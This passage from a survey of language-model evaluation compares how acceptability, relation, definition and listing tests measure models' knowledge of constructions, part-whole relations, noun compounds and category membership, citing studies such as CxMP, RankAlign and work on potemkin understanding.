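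Most of the remaining errors involved closely related pairs. Gemma labelled 42 broader or narrower pairs as "same-as". Some of these cases are debatable. For example, the IEEE thesaurus treats "nanoscale technology" as a narrower topic than "nanotechnology", but the five best models all labelled them "same-as".

Training on one subject also improved performance on another. Without fine-tuning, the best F1 on biomedical topics was 0.669, or 0.716 with reasoning in both orders. After training on 613 pairs of physics topics, it was 0.877. Physics examples would have taught the models little about biomedicine, so most of the improvement probably came from learning what the labels meant and how to use them. The original score therefore understated what the models knew about biomedical topics. The gloss-pair test may also understate what models know, since Cao and colleagues did not fine-tune any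 of the language models.

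## Acceptability and relation tests compared on the same material

Models do much better on BLiMP than on the gloss-pair test, but the two tests differ in their words, models and scoring rules, so the scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from asking about relations. A few studies keep more of these factors constant.

### Sentence patterns and their meanings

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories which hold that people learn sentence patterns, or constructions, together with their meanings. In "Gianna bought Nancy a gift", the pattern tells a reader that the gift was for Nancy, since people can also buy things for themselves. Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, built a benchmark of about 43,000 pairs from nine such constructions. Each pair has the same first sentence followed by either a right or a wrong statement about what it means:

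| Construction | First sentence | Right continuation | Wrong continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. | Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma. |
| Ditransitive | Gianna bought Nancy a gift. | The one who received the gift is Nancy. | The one who received the gift is Gianna. |

"Let alone" places two things on a scale, with the second further along it. The names themselves don't indicate that Emma is harder to help than Lisa, so a model has to infer this from the phrase and the order of the names. A second version of each item tests the same meaning in reverse, by stating who is easier to help or who gave the gift.

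The other constructions include the conative, as in "She kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether she hit it, and the comparative correlative, as in "The harder you work, the stronger you become".

For open models, the test compares the average log probability per token of the first sentence plus each continuation, so guessing gives 50%.

Three native English speakers judged each of 896 items, and the majority was right on 96.65% of them. All three agreed on only 83.59%, which implies that individuals were right about 91% to 93% of the time. On the "let alone" items, the majority was right 97.3% of the time, but individuals were right about 86% to 88% of the time. The conative items are a weak part of the benchmark, because even the majority was right on 67.9% of them.

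### Learning curves

To compare how models learn meaning and grammar, Oba and Sugawara ran CxMP and BLiMP on versions of two OLMo 2 base models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved during training. They scored both benchmarks the same way. BLiMP scores reached roughly 80% after about 50 billion tokens, around 1% of the training text, and then rose by only a point or two. CxMP scores began to improve after about 10 billion tokens and kept rising until the end of training.

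Since the models and the scoring were the same, the different curves must come from the test items. But the items differ in more than whether they test form or meaning. A BLiMP item is a single sentence, while a CxMP item requires the model to connect two sentences and understand the continuation, including phrases such as "more difficult than". Each curve is also an average over many phenomena, so the curves don't show that a model learns the grammar of a particular construction before its meaning.

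Results for other models also suggest that models need a lot of training to learn constructional meaning. Small models trained on about as much text as a child encounters performed near chance. In the Pythia family, performance on most constructions began to improve at around 1.4 billion parameters, but "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved substantially only in the larger models. Performance on the conative did not improve with size, though this may reflect the test items more than the models.

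Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions. Instruction tuning helped the Llama models with patterns such as the ditransitive, but lowered their scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative. These scores were all based on probabilities, so the changes don't just reflect how well the tuned models answer prompts.

### Swapped names and invented words

A model that always picks the first name can get half the ditransitive items right without understanding them, because it will be right about who gave the gift and wrong about who received it. Oba and Sugawara looked for such shortcuts by comparing scores on the two versions of each item and by swapping the names in the first sentence. For example, a model might pick Gianna as the person who provided the receipt in both "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and "Nancy left Gianna with a receipt".

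In the OLMo 2 models, the gaps between versions and between original and swapped sentences started small, grew during training and then shrank. Oba and Sugawara infer that the models guessed at first, then adopted shortcuts and finally became more accurate. That is plausible, although the gaps would also have to shrink as scores approached 100%.

Swapping mattered most for common nouns, as in "The student taught the teacher English", which reverses the usual roles. The gap between the two versions was clearest with labels such as "Name A" and "Name B". So a control that removes one cue can make the text unusual enough to encourage models to rely on another.

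Another experiment tested Llama 3.1 70B on four constructions, replacing the content words with invented ones but keeping words like "the" and endings like "-ed". Scores fell sharply, to slightly above chance. They fell less for the two constructions that contain a preposition, such as "into", which the researchers also kept.

The model apparently relied heavily on familiar words to interpret the patterns. But some of the drop may come from measuring probabilities on strange text. In Pasternak's experiments with invented emphasis markers, strange text hurt probability comparisons more than forced choices. The comparison with people is also indirect, because nobody gave people the invented CxMP items. An earlier experiment found that people can get some meaning from sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax", but it used a different task.

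### GPT-5 and the change of method

GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions accurately, which none of the open models did. However, the researchers could not read its probabilities, so they showed it both texts, labelled A and B in random order, and asked which was more likely. GPT-5 therefore differed from the 70-billion-parameter Llama in both training and test format. Pasternak found that forced choice can produce higher scores than probability comparison within a single model, so the gap between GPT-5 and Llama may be larger or smaller than the difference in what they know. Giving Llama the same prompt would have helped to separate the effects of training and test format.

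GPT-5 may have had another advantage. The researchers used a version of it to write the first sentences and scored only the pairs that a language model had judged consistent. If that model was also GPT-5, this filtering would have removed some items that GPT-5 was likely to get wrong.

### The form and meaning of "let alone"

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, made a closer comparison by testing the same models on both the form and the meaning of the "let alone" construction. They trained two 97-million-parameter models on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, where "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times. They then trained more models on versions of the corpus with some sentences removed.

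Three tests concerned the form of "let alone", which normally needs a negation, can't appear in sentences like "It is … that …", and can't join two full clauses. The fourth concerned its meaning. If someone "couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", the red crate should be heavier.

For a text w of N words after a context c, the score is

S(w) = (1/N) [log P(w | c) − log P_U(w)]

where P_U(w) is the product of the words' overall frequencies. Subtracting it stops common words from raising the score. In the meaning test, the right and wrong continuations contain the same words, so this correction cancels out.

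The researchers also replaced "let alone" with "and" in each item, because all the form changes are acceptable with "and". A model passes if the change lowers the score at least as much with "let alone" as with "and". This must hold for both orders of the colours, so the researchers put chance at 25%.

| What the models should reject | Full corpus | Without "let alone" and similar phrases | Without the words "let" and "alone" |
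|---|---|---|---|
| I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate. | 98.6% | 91.9% | 62.9% |
| It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift. | 96.5% | 93.7% | 7.7% |
| I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone I couldn't lift the red crate. | 88.1% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate. The blue crate is heavier than the red crate. | 4.9% | 9.3% | 6.4% |

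The models did well on form even with no examples of "let alone" in their training text, so they must have learned the restrictions from other sentences. But a model can also pass a form test for the wrong reason. In the first row, the models that had never seen either word still scored 62.9% on negation. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that "and" may be slightly less likely in negative sentences, which would make "let alone" look better by comparison.

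A model could score 4.9% on meaning without having learned the opposite meaning. Suppose a model ignores the order of the colours in the first sentence and always prefers the statement that the red crate is heavier. It will always be right in one order and wrong in the other, and so score 0%. On CxMP, which counts each item separately, the same model would score 50%. The two studies' results for small models are therefore consistent, even though they are near chance on one test and far below it on the other.

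Requiring models to pass in both orders makes the gap between form and meaning look larger than it would if each order were scored separately. A model with a fixed preference can pass both orders of a form test, because the right answer doesn't depend on the colours, but it can never pass both orders of the meaning test. However, the models' preferences between the two continuations were also very weak, so they do seem to lack sensitivity to meaning.

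The models may have failed because they had not learned what "let alone" means, or because they could not draw conclusions about weight from any sentence about lifting. A useful control would state the facts in plainer words, such as "I couldn't lift the blue crate, and the red crate was even harder to lift", and use the same continuations. If the models failed that too, the problem would not be specific to "let alone".

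GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same meaning items, so they are solvable. But it is a far larger model, and its prompt named the "let alone" construction and included an instruction to consider the meaning of the text. We therefore can't tell from its score whether the small models would have done better with a different method.

### One relation tested five ways

Proietti and Lenci used different methods to test the same relation, the one between parts and wholes. They took pairs of parts and wholes from lists in which 725 people had described the features of everyday things, and from ConceptNet, whose parts tend to be more technical. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, its chat version and GPT-4. These models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models know, and the disagreements between the methods are more useful.

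In the prompted tests, a model answered questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" or judged the corresponding statements true or false. Whenever it was right, the researchers reversed the pair and asked again. They counted the model as knowing a pair only if it accepted the true version and rejected the reversal. Guessing would meet this criterion 25% of the time.

| Test | Llama 2 | Llama 2 chat | GPT-4 |
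|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ConceptNet pairs | Poor | Poor | 69% |
| Statements, ConceptNet pairs | Poor | Poor | 66% |
| Listed parts that were correct | Not tested | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| Questions about its own listed parts | Not tested | Failed most | 81% |
| Statements about its own listed parts | Not tested | Failed most | 75% |
| Sentence probability | About 75% | About 75% | Not tested |

In most cases, the models readily accepted the true versions but failed because they also accepted the reversals. If the test had asked only "Is the wheel a part of the car?", the Llama models would have seemed to know the relation well.

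The models' sentence probabilities favoured the right direction about 75% of the time. The probability test requires only one successful comparison, while the prompted test requires two right answers, so the apparently large advantage over prompting may partly reflect this difference.

The signal detection model from the section on yes/no answers gives an idea of how much this could matter. A model that picks the right sentence 75% of the time has a d′ of about 0.95. With the same sensitivity, it would meet the criterion for the following share of pairs, assuming its two answers are independent:

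| True statements accepted | Reversals accepted | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (no bias) | 32% | 47% |
| 90% | 63% | 33% |
| 97% | 82% | 17% |

A strong bias towards "yes" could push the prompted score below the guessing rate even if prompts and probabilities drew on the same knowledge. The Llama models may also have had trouble with the prompts. Correcting for yes bias within each pair would have helped separate the two explanations.

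Common phrases such as "part of the car" could also have raised the probability scores. As a baseline, Proietti and Lenci used random objects, as in "The zebra is a part of the table", and the models scored around 50%. This shows that the models didn't generally favor one order, but zebras and tables are both wholes. A stricter baseline would pair real parts with the wrong wholes, as in "The wheel is a part of the bird" and "The bird is a part of the wheel". If models gave the first sentence the higher probability about 75% of the time, they might have learned only which words usually name parts.

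The comparison between questions and statements is cleaner, because the pairs, the model and the scoring stay the same. GPT-4 did 3 points worse on statements with ConceptNet pairs and 6 points worse with its own parts. On average, the Llama models also did worse on statements. The prompt may partly explain the base model's result, because all five worked examples in its statement prompt were phrased as questions, such as "Is the wing a part of the aeroplane?", with "true" or "false" as the answer.

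Both tuned models were very good at listing parts. GPT-4 produced 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and the researchers checked about 4,000 of them by hand. Llama 2 chat produced 4,242 correct parts for 761 objects. Its occasional errors included listing particular temples, such as Luxor, as parts of a temple. GPT-4 failed the two-way test on 19% to 25% of its own pairs, even though nearly all of those pairs were correct.

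Listing and verification require different abilities, even for the same pairs, so this gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 was unsure whether those things were parts. The listing prompt already specified which object was the whole, so the model never had to reject the reverse relation. It could also leave out parts it identified less reliably.

### Parts and wholes as vectors

The last method did not use the models' answers at all. A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each word or piece of a word. If it represented "part of" in a simple way, the difference between the vectors for "wheel" and "car" might point in roughly the same direction as the difference between those for "wing" and "bird". Proietti and Lenci estimated this direction by averaging over n pairs:

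v = (1/n) Σ (partᵢ − wholeᵢ)

They then measured how well each pair's difference lined up with v, leaving that pair out of the average. For 1,742 pairs in the two Llama models, 69% to 73% of the differences pointed at least slightly toward v, but only 10% to 14% lined up with it better than the best random pair did.

The alignment was much stronger within a category. Parts of birds had an average score of 44 along a direction calculated from birds, but only 8 along the direction for mammals, 3 for buildings and −2 for vehicles. The study concludes that the vectors encode something like "part of a bird" and "part of a vehicle" but no general relation.

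Even the category directions may have little to do with parthood. The 51 vehicle pairs came from seven vehicles, so many of the differences came from subtracting the same vector and would have pointed in similar directions whatever the relation. The vectors also came only from the models' input and output layers. A model could work out the relation between two words in its intermediate layers, so it could still answer well despite a weak pattern here.

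### Judging and interpreting new compounds

New combinations of nouns, such as "cactus fish", allow a different comparison, between asking whether a phrase makes sense and asking what it means. In *Flexible and fast*, Connell and Lynott (2013) put these two questions to separate groups of people about the same 27 compounds. The first group pressed a key to say whether each phrase made sense. The second pressed a key to say whether they could think of a meaning, and then typed it.

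| Compound | Judged sensible | Interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Spider moth | 81.0% | 100% |
| Octopus apartment | 31.8% | 76.5% |
| Elephant complaint | 23.8% | 81.2% |
| Piano cow | 0% | 60.0% |
| All 27 | 31.6% | 68.5% |

People accepted a phrase as sensible after 2.6 seconds on average, but took 3.3 seconds to say that they had thought of a meaning. Many phrases that seemed like nonsense at first could be interpreted. For example, an "elephant complaint" could be a large complaint, or one about elephants in the area.

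In both tasks, people were more likely to accept pairs of nouns that often occur near each other in text. They also accepted these pairs faster, but only in the first task, which suggests that thinking of a meaning takes more than familiarity. So people also use word association as a shortcut when the question allows it.

The question clearly changed the answers, but the experiment can't show whether the second question brought out more understanding or just made people more willing to say "yes". Most people in earlier studies had been able to interpret all 27 compounds, so there were no meaningless ones to test for a bias toward "yes".

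### What GPT-3 did with compounds

Early studies of language models focused on interpretation. In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, Coil and Shwartz (2023) asked GPT-3 to explain familiar compounds and rare or new ones, and had people judge the explanations. The judges accepted 95.64% of its explanations for familiar compounds and 83.81% for new ones. They accepted 73.33% of the explanations that other people wrote for the new compounds, but those people were crowd workers paid per item, so they had a reason to hurry.

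In one failure, GPT-3 explained "chocolate crocodile" as a large reptile native to Africa. This correctly describes a crocodile but not the compound, and it illustrates how a model can fall back on memorised text. For familiar compounds, correct explanations shared more short word sequences with a large collection of web text than incorrect ones did, but for new compounds the incorrect explanations shared more.

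Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, tested which relation GPT-3 chose between the two nouns in a compound, such as purpose, material or location. For 38 new compounds made of real words, such as "stew skillet", its choices correlated with people's at up to 0.93. When the researchers replaced the nouns with random strings, such as "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv", and defined each string in the prompt, the correlation fell to 0.105.

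Many of GPT-3's answers in this test were unusable, and about 30% of those reversed the two nouns. It might describe a banana table as a kind of banana. This gets the direction of the relation wrong, much like accepting that a bird is part of a wing. Li and colleagues conclude that the good results with real words may reflect how people usually use those words rather than a grasp of how compounds work.

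But the invented-word test also required GPT-3 to keep track of two strange strings and their definitions. And the comparison used human answers about the earlier compounds, because no one had interpreted the new ones. The low correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the reversals.

Neither study asked GPT-3 whether the compounds made sense, so the human comparison has no model counterpart. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examines a newer test with questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?", which test hypernymy for phrases a model has probably never seen. The best language model did better on new phrases than a program that reasoned only by analogy with known ones, which suggests that the model was combining the meanings of the words. This result doesn't show whether the same model would call "counterfeit scarf" a sensible phrase.

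### Separating the question from the method

These studies differ in how many explanations they leave open:

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP and CxMP during training | Models, use of probabilities, scoring | Question, sentences, need to connect two sentences |
| Form and meaning of "let alone" | Small models, construction, use of probabilities | Question, need to connect two sentences, effect of requiring both orders |
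| Llama and GPT-5 on CxMP | Items | Model, use of probabilities or prompts |
| Part-whole questions and sentence probabilities | Llama models, pairs | Use of prompts or probabilities, scoring |
| Sensibility and interpretation of compounds | Compounds | Question, people |

The "let alone" study gives the best evidence that the question itself affects results, since it used no prompts and the models still did well on form and badly on meaning. The part-whole results are compatible with a real advantage for probabilities over prompts, but the change in scoring could explain much of the difference. The effect of the method was clearer in the Mistral results from Kauf and colleagues, where forced choice and sentence probability had the same 50% guessing rate. The CxMP results do not separate GPT-5's abilities from the effect of prompting it.

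To separate question and method properly, an experimenter would have to vary both with the same pairs and models:

| | Compare probabilities | Prompt for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | "The wing is part of the bird" against its reversal | "Which of these two sentences makes more sense?" |
| Relation | "part" against "whole" after "Of the wing and the bird, the wing is the" | "Of the wing and the bird, is the wing the part or the whole?" |

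Each test would need a version with the two nouns swapped, and all four would need the same rule for combining the answers. Differences between the rows would then reflect the question, and differences between the columns would reflect the method. The effect of the question might also depend on the method. For example, a model could do worse on the relation question only when prompted, which would suggest a problem with the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge about wings and birds.

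## Producing an answer versus judging one

Completing "A robin is a kind of …" requires a model to produce a category, while answering "Is a robin a kind of bird?" only requires it to judge one it is given. If a model completes the sentence with "bird" but answers "no" to the question, its answers conflict. Researchers call this mismatch the generator-validator gap, because the model generates an answer in one test and validates it in the other.

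Producing answers can look easier or harder than judging them. GPT-4 did better at listing the parts of objects than at verifying its own lists, while other models recognise right answers that they leave out when producing their own. These results are compatible because a list can be accurate but incomplete. A model judging candidates has to assess whatever the experimenter chose, including answers it would never have produced.

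### Comparing scores over many candidates

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, describe both kinds of mismatch in Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. It answers that poodles are mammals but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

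To measure the gap, they give every candidate answer two scores. The generator score is

l_G = log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the answer's first token after the incomplete sentence. The validator score is

l_V = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

after a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" They then calculate the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates, including the wrong ones.

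Earlier work by Xiang Lisa Li and others took the answer a model had generated and checked whether the model accepted it. That method covers only answers the model already favours, and the result depends heavily on how readily the model says "yes". Two small models show how much this matters for hypernymy:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers accepted | 92.7% | 5.0% |
| Correlation between scores | 0.764 | 0.785 |
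| Validator AUROC | 0.970 | 0.959 |

The two models have almost equal correlations and separate true categories from false ones about equally well, but in the first row Gemma is consistent while Llama's judgments contradict its own completions nearly every time. Most likely, Llama has a strong bias towards answering "no", which would lower the first score and leave the other two unchanged. Llama's completions may also have been worse, so that some of its rejections were correct.

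A high correlation can also be misleading. If a model does both tasks well, true categories score high on both and false ones score low on both, which produces a high correlation even if the scores are unrelated within each group. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation within each group, and Gemma's fell to 0.548 for true pairs and 0.451 for false ones.

A perfect model might not score 1, though. A poodle is a dog, a mammal, an animal and a pet, and these answers split the probability of the next word. A validator can give "yes" a probability near 1 for each of them. A model could therefore rank "dog" highest as a completion, as most people would, and still accept "mammal" with equal confidence.

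### Training a model to agree with itself

RankAlign is also the name of a training method for closing the gap. It takes two candidate answers, checks which one the generator finds more likely, and trains the model to give "yes" a higher probability for that one. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

−log σ(β [log P(yes | q₁) − log P(yes | q₂)])

where q₁ is the yes/no question about the likelier answer and q₂ is the question about the other. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Nothing in the formula refers to the right answer. If the generator ranks a false category above a true one, the validator learns the same mistake.

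Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to match the validator. These are the results for Gemma on hypernymy:

| | Before training | Validator trained to match generator | Generator trained to match validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all pairs | 0.764 | 0.942 | 0.871 |
| Correlation, true pairs | 0.548 | 0.875 | 0.732 |
| Correlation, false pairs | 0.451 | 0.890 | 0.737 |
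| Validator AUROC | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.956 |
| Generator accuracy | 83.7% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

In this measure of generator accuracy, a candidate counts as accepted if it ranks among the model's 100 most likely continuations. Half the pairs are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Matching the validator to the generator nearly closed the gap but made the validator slightly less accurate. The improvement carried over to new words, with the correlation still at 0.933 when the test shared no words or categories with the training data. Matching the generator to the validator closed less of the gap but made the generator noticeably more accurate, so it may be the better choice when accuracy matters more than agreement.

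Other tasks showed larger declines. On synonyms, the main method raised Gemma's correlation from 0.584 to 0.766, but its generator accuracy fell from 77.7% to 51.1%, which is about chance. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 3B accepted every right answer before training and only 5% afterwards. That test contained no wrong answers, so it can't show whether Llama lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or just became less likely to say "yes" in general. A general drop in "yes" answers is quite possible, because the training loss depends only on the difference between two "yes" probabilities and would not change if both fell by the same amount.

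### Defining a concept and applying it

Researchers can also compare production with judgment by asking a model for a definition and then testing whether it can use the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that models often define concepts they don't understand. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

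The study's argument starts from how exams work for people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions, which the study calls a keystone, can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. If a person's f agrees with f* on every question in the keystone, then f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs elsewhere. Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, so an exam that works for people may not work for models.

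The experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate examples that met extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

The potemkin rate covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly:

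potemkin rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so the formula doubles the error rate on that task. For generation and editing, the study sets chance at zero, so the rate is the share of errors.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Questions answered wrongly | Range of rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% | 0.47–0.66 |
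| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

Classification has the highest potemkin rate even though the models got nearly three quarters of the questions right.

These results are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models is a poor predictor of whether it can apply the concept. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand the concept, because that conclusion assumes that a correct definition is enough to show understanding in people and that the other tasks depend on little besides the concept.

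Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found only modest improvement. But their standard for understanding was severe, because a model had to answer ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

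They also considered whether the tasks were too hard, and responded with examples of errors that people who understood the concepts would not make, such as offering words that plainly don't rhyme. But they did not measure how often people fail the tasks, and the results for each subject suggest that difficulty matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all nine of its generation tasks in game theory, but only 18% of those on psychological biases. A game theory task might ask for a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose one action with a specified probability. Someone could understand that idea and still make a mistake in the algebra.

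With psychological biases, the models had more trouble classifying examples than writing them. They failed no more than 27% of the generation tasks but misclassified between 31% and 41% of the examples. Those examples were Reddit posts, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". Some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous post.

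### Judging one's own examples

Another experiment in the same study needs no answer key. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate prompt, judges whether the text is an example. If the judgment contradicts the first answer, at least one of them must be wrong. The study's measure of incoherence is the rate of disagreement, doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

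The average was 0.22, so about 11% of the answers conflicted. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but still made many errors, with potemkin rates of 0.39 to 0.52 on the main tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherent concepts, but that explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1 well.

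They also tried a more general procedure. When a model answered a question from the exam-style benchmark MMLU correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, meaning that about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. They treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because graders can also miss errors. But the rate also counts arithmetic slips as misunderstanding, along with failures to insert a subtle error for the grader to find when instructed to. The model o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test but almost never contradicted itself on the other, so the two tests seem to measure different things.

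In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) applied the same basic idea to newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran 12 tests on 491 concepts taken from benchmark questions. Six concern categories and properties. In one, a model lists examples of a concept and then answers whether all of them are valid. In another, it lists properties the concept reliably has and then checks that list.

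The adjusted score is

(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 corresponds to chance and 1 to perfect agreement. Chance agreement is 50% in these tests.

| What the model produces and then judges | Agreement | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| One valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| One invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| A list of examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties | 89% | 0.77 |

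The score for lists of examples is low, but the test is stricter than the one for single examples because one doubtful item is enough to fail a whole list. A model that accepted each of its examples 98% of the time would accept every item in a ten-item list only about 82% of the time. The prompt may also have caused errors, because its first sample answer lists "rose, sunflower, daisy" as examples of "tulip", and none of these is a kind of tulip. A model that copied this pattern would produce a bad list and then be right to reject it.

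Response bias could push the scores the other way. In all six tests, "yes" is the answer that keeps the model consistent with itself, even when the question is whether something is an invalid example. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get a perfect score, and adjusting for chance would not change that. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this bias from consistency needs more work. It would help to ask half the questions in the opposite form, so that "no" is the consistent answer.

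Both studies tested GPT-4o. It was the least coherent model in the first, but its answers nearly always agreed with one another on several of the category tests in the second. The concepts and prompts differed, so a single consistency score probably can't describe how a model handles concepts in general. Some of the disagreement is random variation. When the researchers repeated 200 test items five times each, an average of 92% of an item's runs gave the majority result for that item.

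A model can be consistent and still wrong, since it can make the same mistake when producing an answer and when judging one. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed, even after accounting for scores on medical exam questions. This result is only suggestive because they tested so few models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The association across models also became much weaker without one test, in which models had to recognise a right answer with incomplete reasoning.

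### Leaving out right answers

Asking models to check the items they listed can't reveal the ones they left out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied omissions by giving models tasks with known sets of right answers. In the simplest task, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fit or judged each of the 15 separately. The prompt contained all the candidates, so the model didn't have to recall any words.

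They scored both methods with F1, which is low if a model includes wrong words or omits right ones. As Qwen2.5 models increased in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing and from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging, so a gap remained between the two tasks.

Part of the problem was the form of the answer. Words that weren't in the prompt made up 42% of the 3-billion-parameter model's output. When the researchers had models mark every word as fitting or not, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it scored for judging. Yet models of up to 14 billion parameters scored at least 0.98 when they expressed the rule as a short computer program, which the researchers then ran on the list. The models could evidently restate the rule, so a poor list did not show that they had misunderstood it.

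Newer models did better, especially when they could reason first:

| Model | Listing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.673 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.881 | 0.961 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 0.964 | 0.999 |

Reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Claude Opus 4.8, probably because it let the models judge each word against the rule before writing the list.

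Few conceptual relations follow such a simple rule. No spelling test can find all the synonyms of a word or all the parts of a bird. Chen and colleagues also asked models to list every English word with a given meaning, with WordNet as the answer key. The largest Qwen model listed 58% of WordNet's synonyms. When it judged words individually, its F1 was 0.79, so it must have accepted at least 65% of the synonyms. Its lists also contained many words missing from WordNet, though some may have been real synonyms. The researchers did not test whether reasoning would help with this task.

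Omissions are also hard to notice afterwards. In another experiment, models reviewed lists of synonyms after the researchers had either added two wrong words or removed two right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong words removed | Missing words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% |

The largest model restored more words partly because it added so many. It proposed an average of 5.5 extra words even for lists that already matched the answer key. Since WordNet is incomplete, some of those additions may have been right.

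GPT-5.1 also reviewed the lists based on spelling rules, which don't have this problem. It caught 94% of the wrong words, but also removed words from 64% of the lists that had no errors. It restored 64% of the missing words, but added words to 54% of the correct lists. The gap between the two rates was 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

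A model that omits "feather" from a list of a bird's parts may still know that feathers are parts of birds, so an experimenter should ask about the omitted parts directly. If a model writes the answer key for a test of relations, the key will probably lack some valid answers, and a review by another model may not find them.

### People also list less than they know

People also leave things out. Psychologists have long studied concepts by asking people to list features, such as "has wings" for a bird. Some studies then ask people whether a feature listed for one concept is also true of others. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck", which most people list for giraffes and swans but for few other things. When asked, most also agree that it is true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

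People tend to mention properties that set a thing apart. A giraffe's long neck is useful to mention because it distinguishes giraffes from other animals, but few people would think to mention a cello's long neck. This tendency explains why the lists behind COMPS so rarely included the fact that animals breathe.

Suresh and colleagues tried to measure how much feature lists leave out. They had 50 people list features for 786 concepts, which produced an average of about 20 features per concept. Checking every concept against about 8,200 features would have taken more than six million judgments, so they used language models. Flan-T5 XXL judged every pair first, and GPT-4o checked the ones it accepted. This raised the average to about 700 features.

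That figure is not a direct measurement of human knowledge. The researchers compared the models' answers with people's on about 6,100 combinations and found a d′ above 3, which is very good. But they used only combinations on which everyone had agreed, which excluded roughly 40% of the original sample. If the models wrongly accepted just 2% of false features, each concept would gain about 150 of them. The 20 listed features may also be an underestimate, because each person saw at most 75 concepts, so fewer than five people listed features for the average concept.

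A second experiment suggests that many of the added features are real. Students chose which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a flute or a geyser was more like an accordion. The researchers picked 1,424 cases in which the original lists and the expanded ones predicted different choices. In 86% of these cases, most students made the choice that the expanded lists predicted. Features that people hadn't listed evidently helped to predict how they compared things.

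A gap between what a model lists and what it verifies therefore doesn't by itself suggest that the model lacks a concept. But the human results explain omissions better than contradictions. Someone who doesn't mention a duck's long neck and later agrees that it has one has not changed their mind. A model that calls olives fruit and then denies it has given incompatible answers, although these could reflect the botanical and culinary senses of "fruit".

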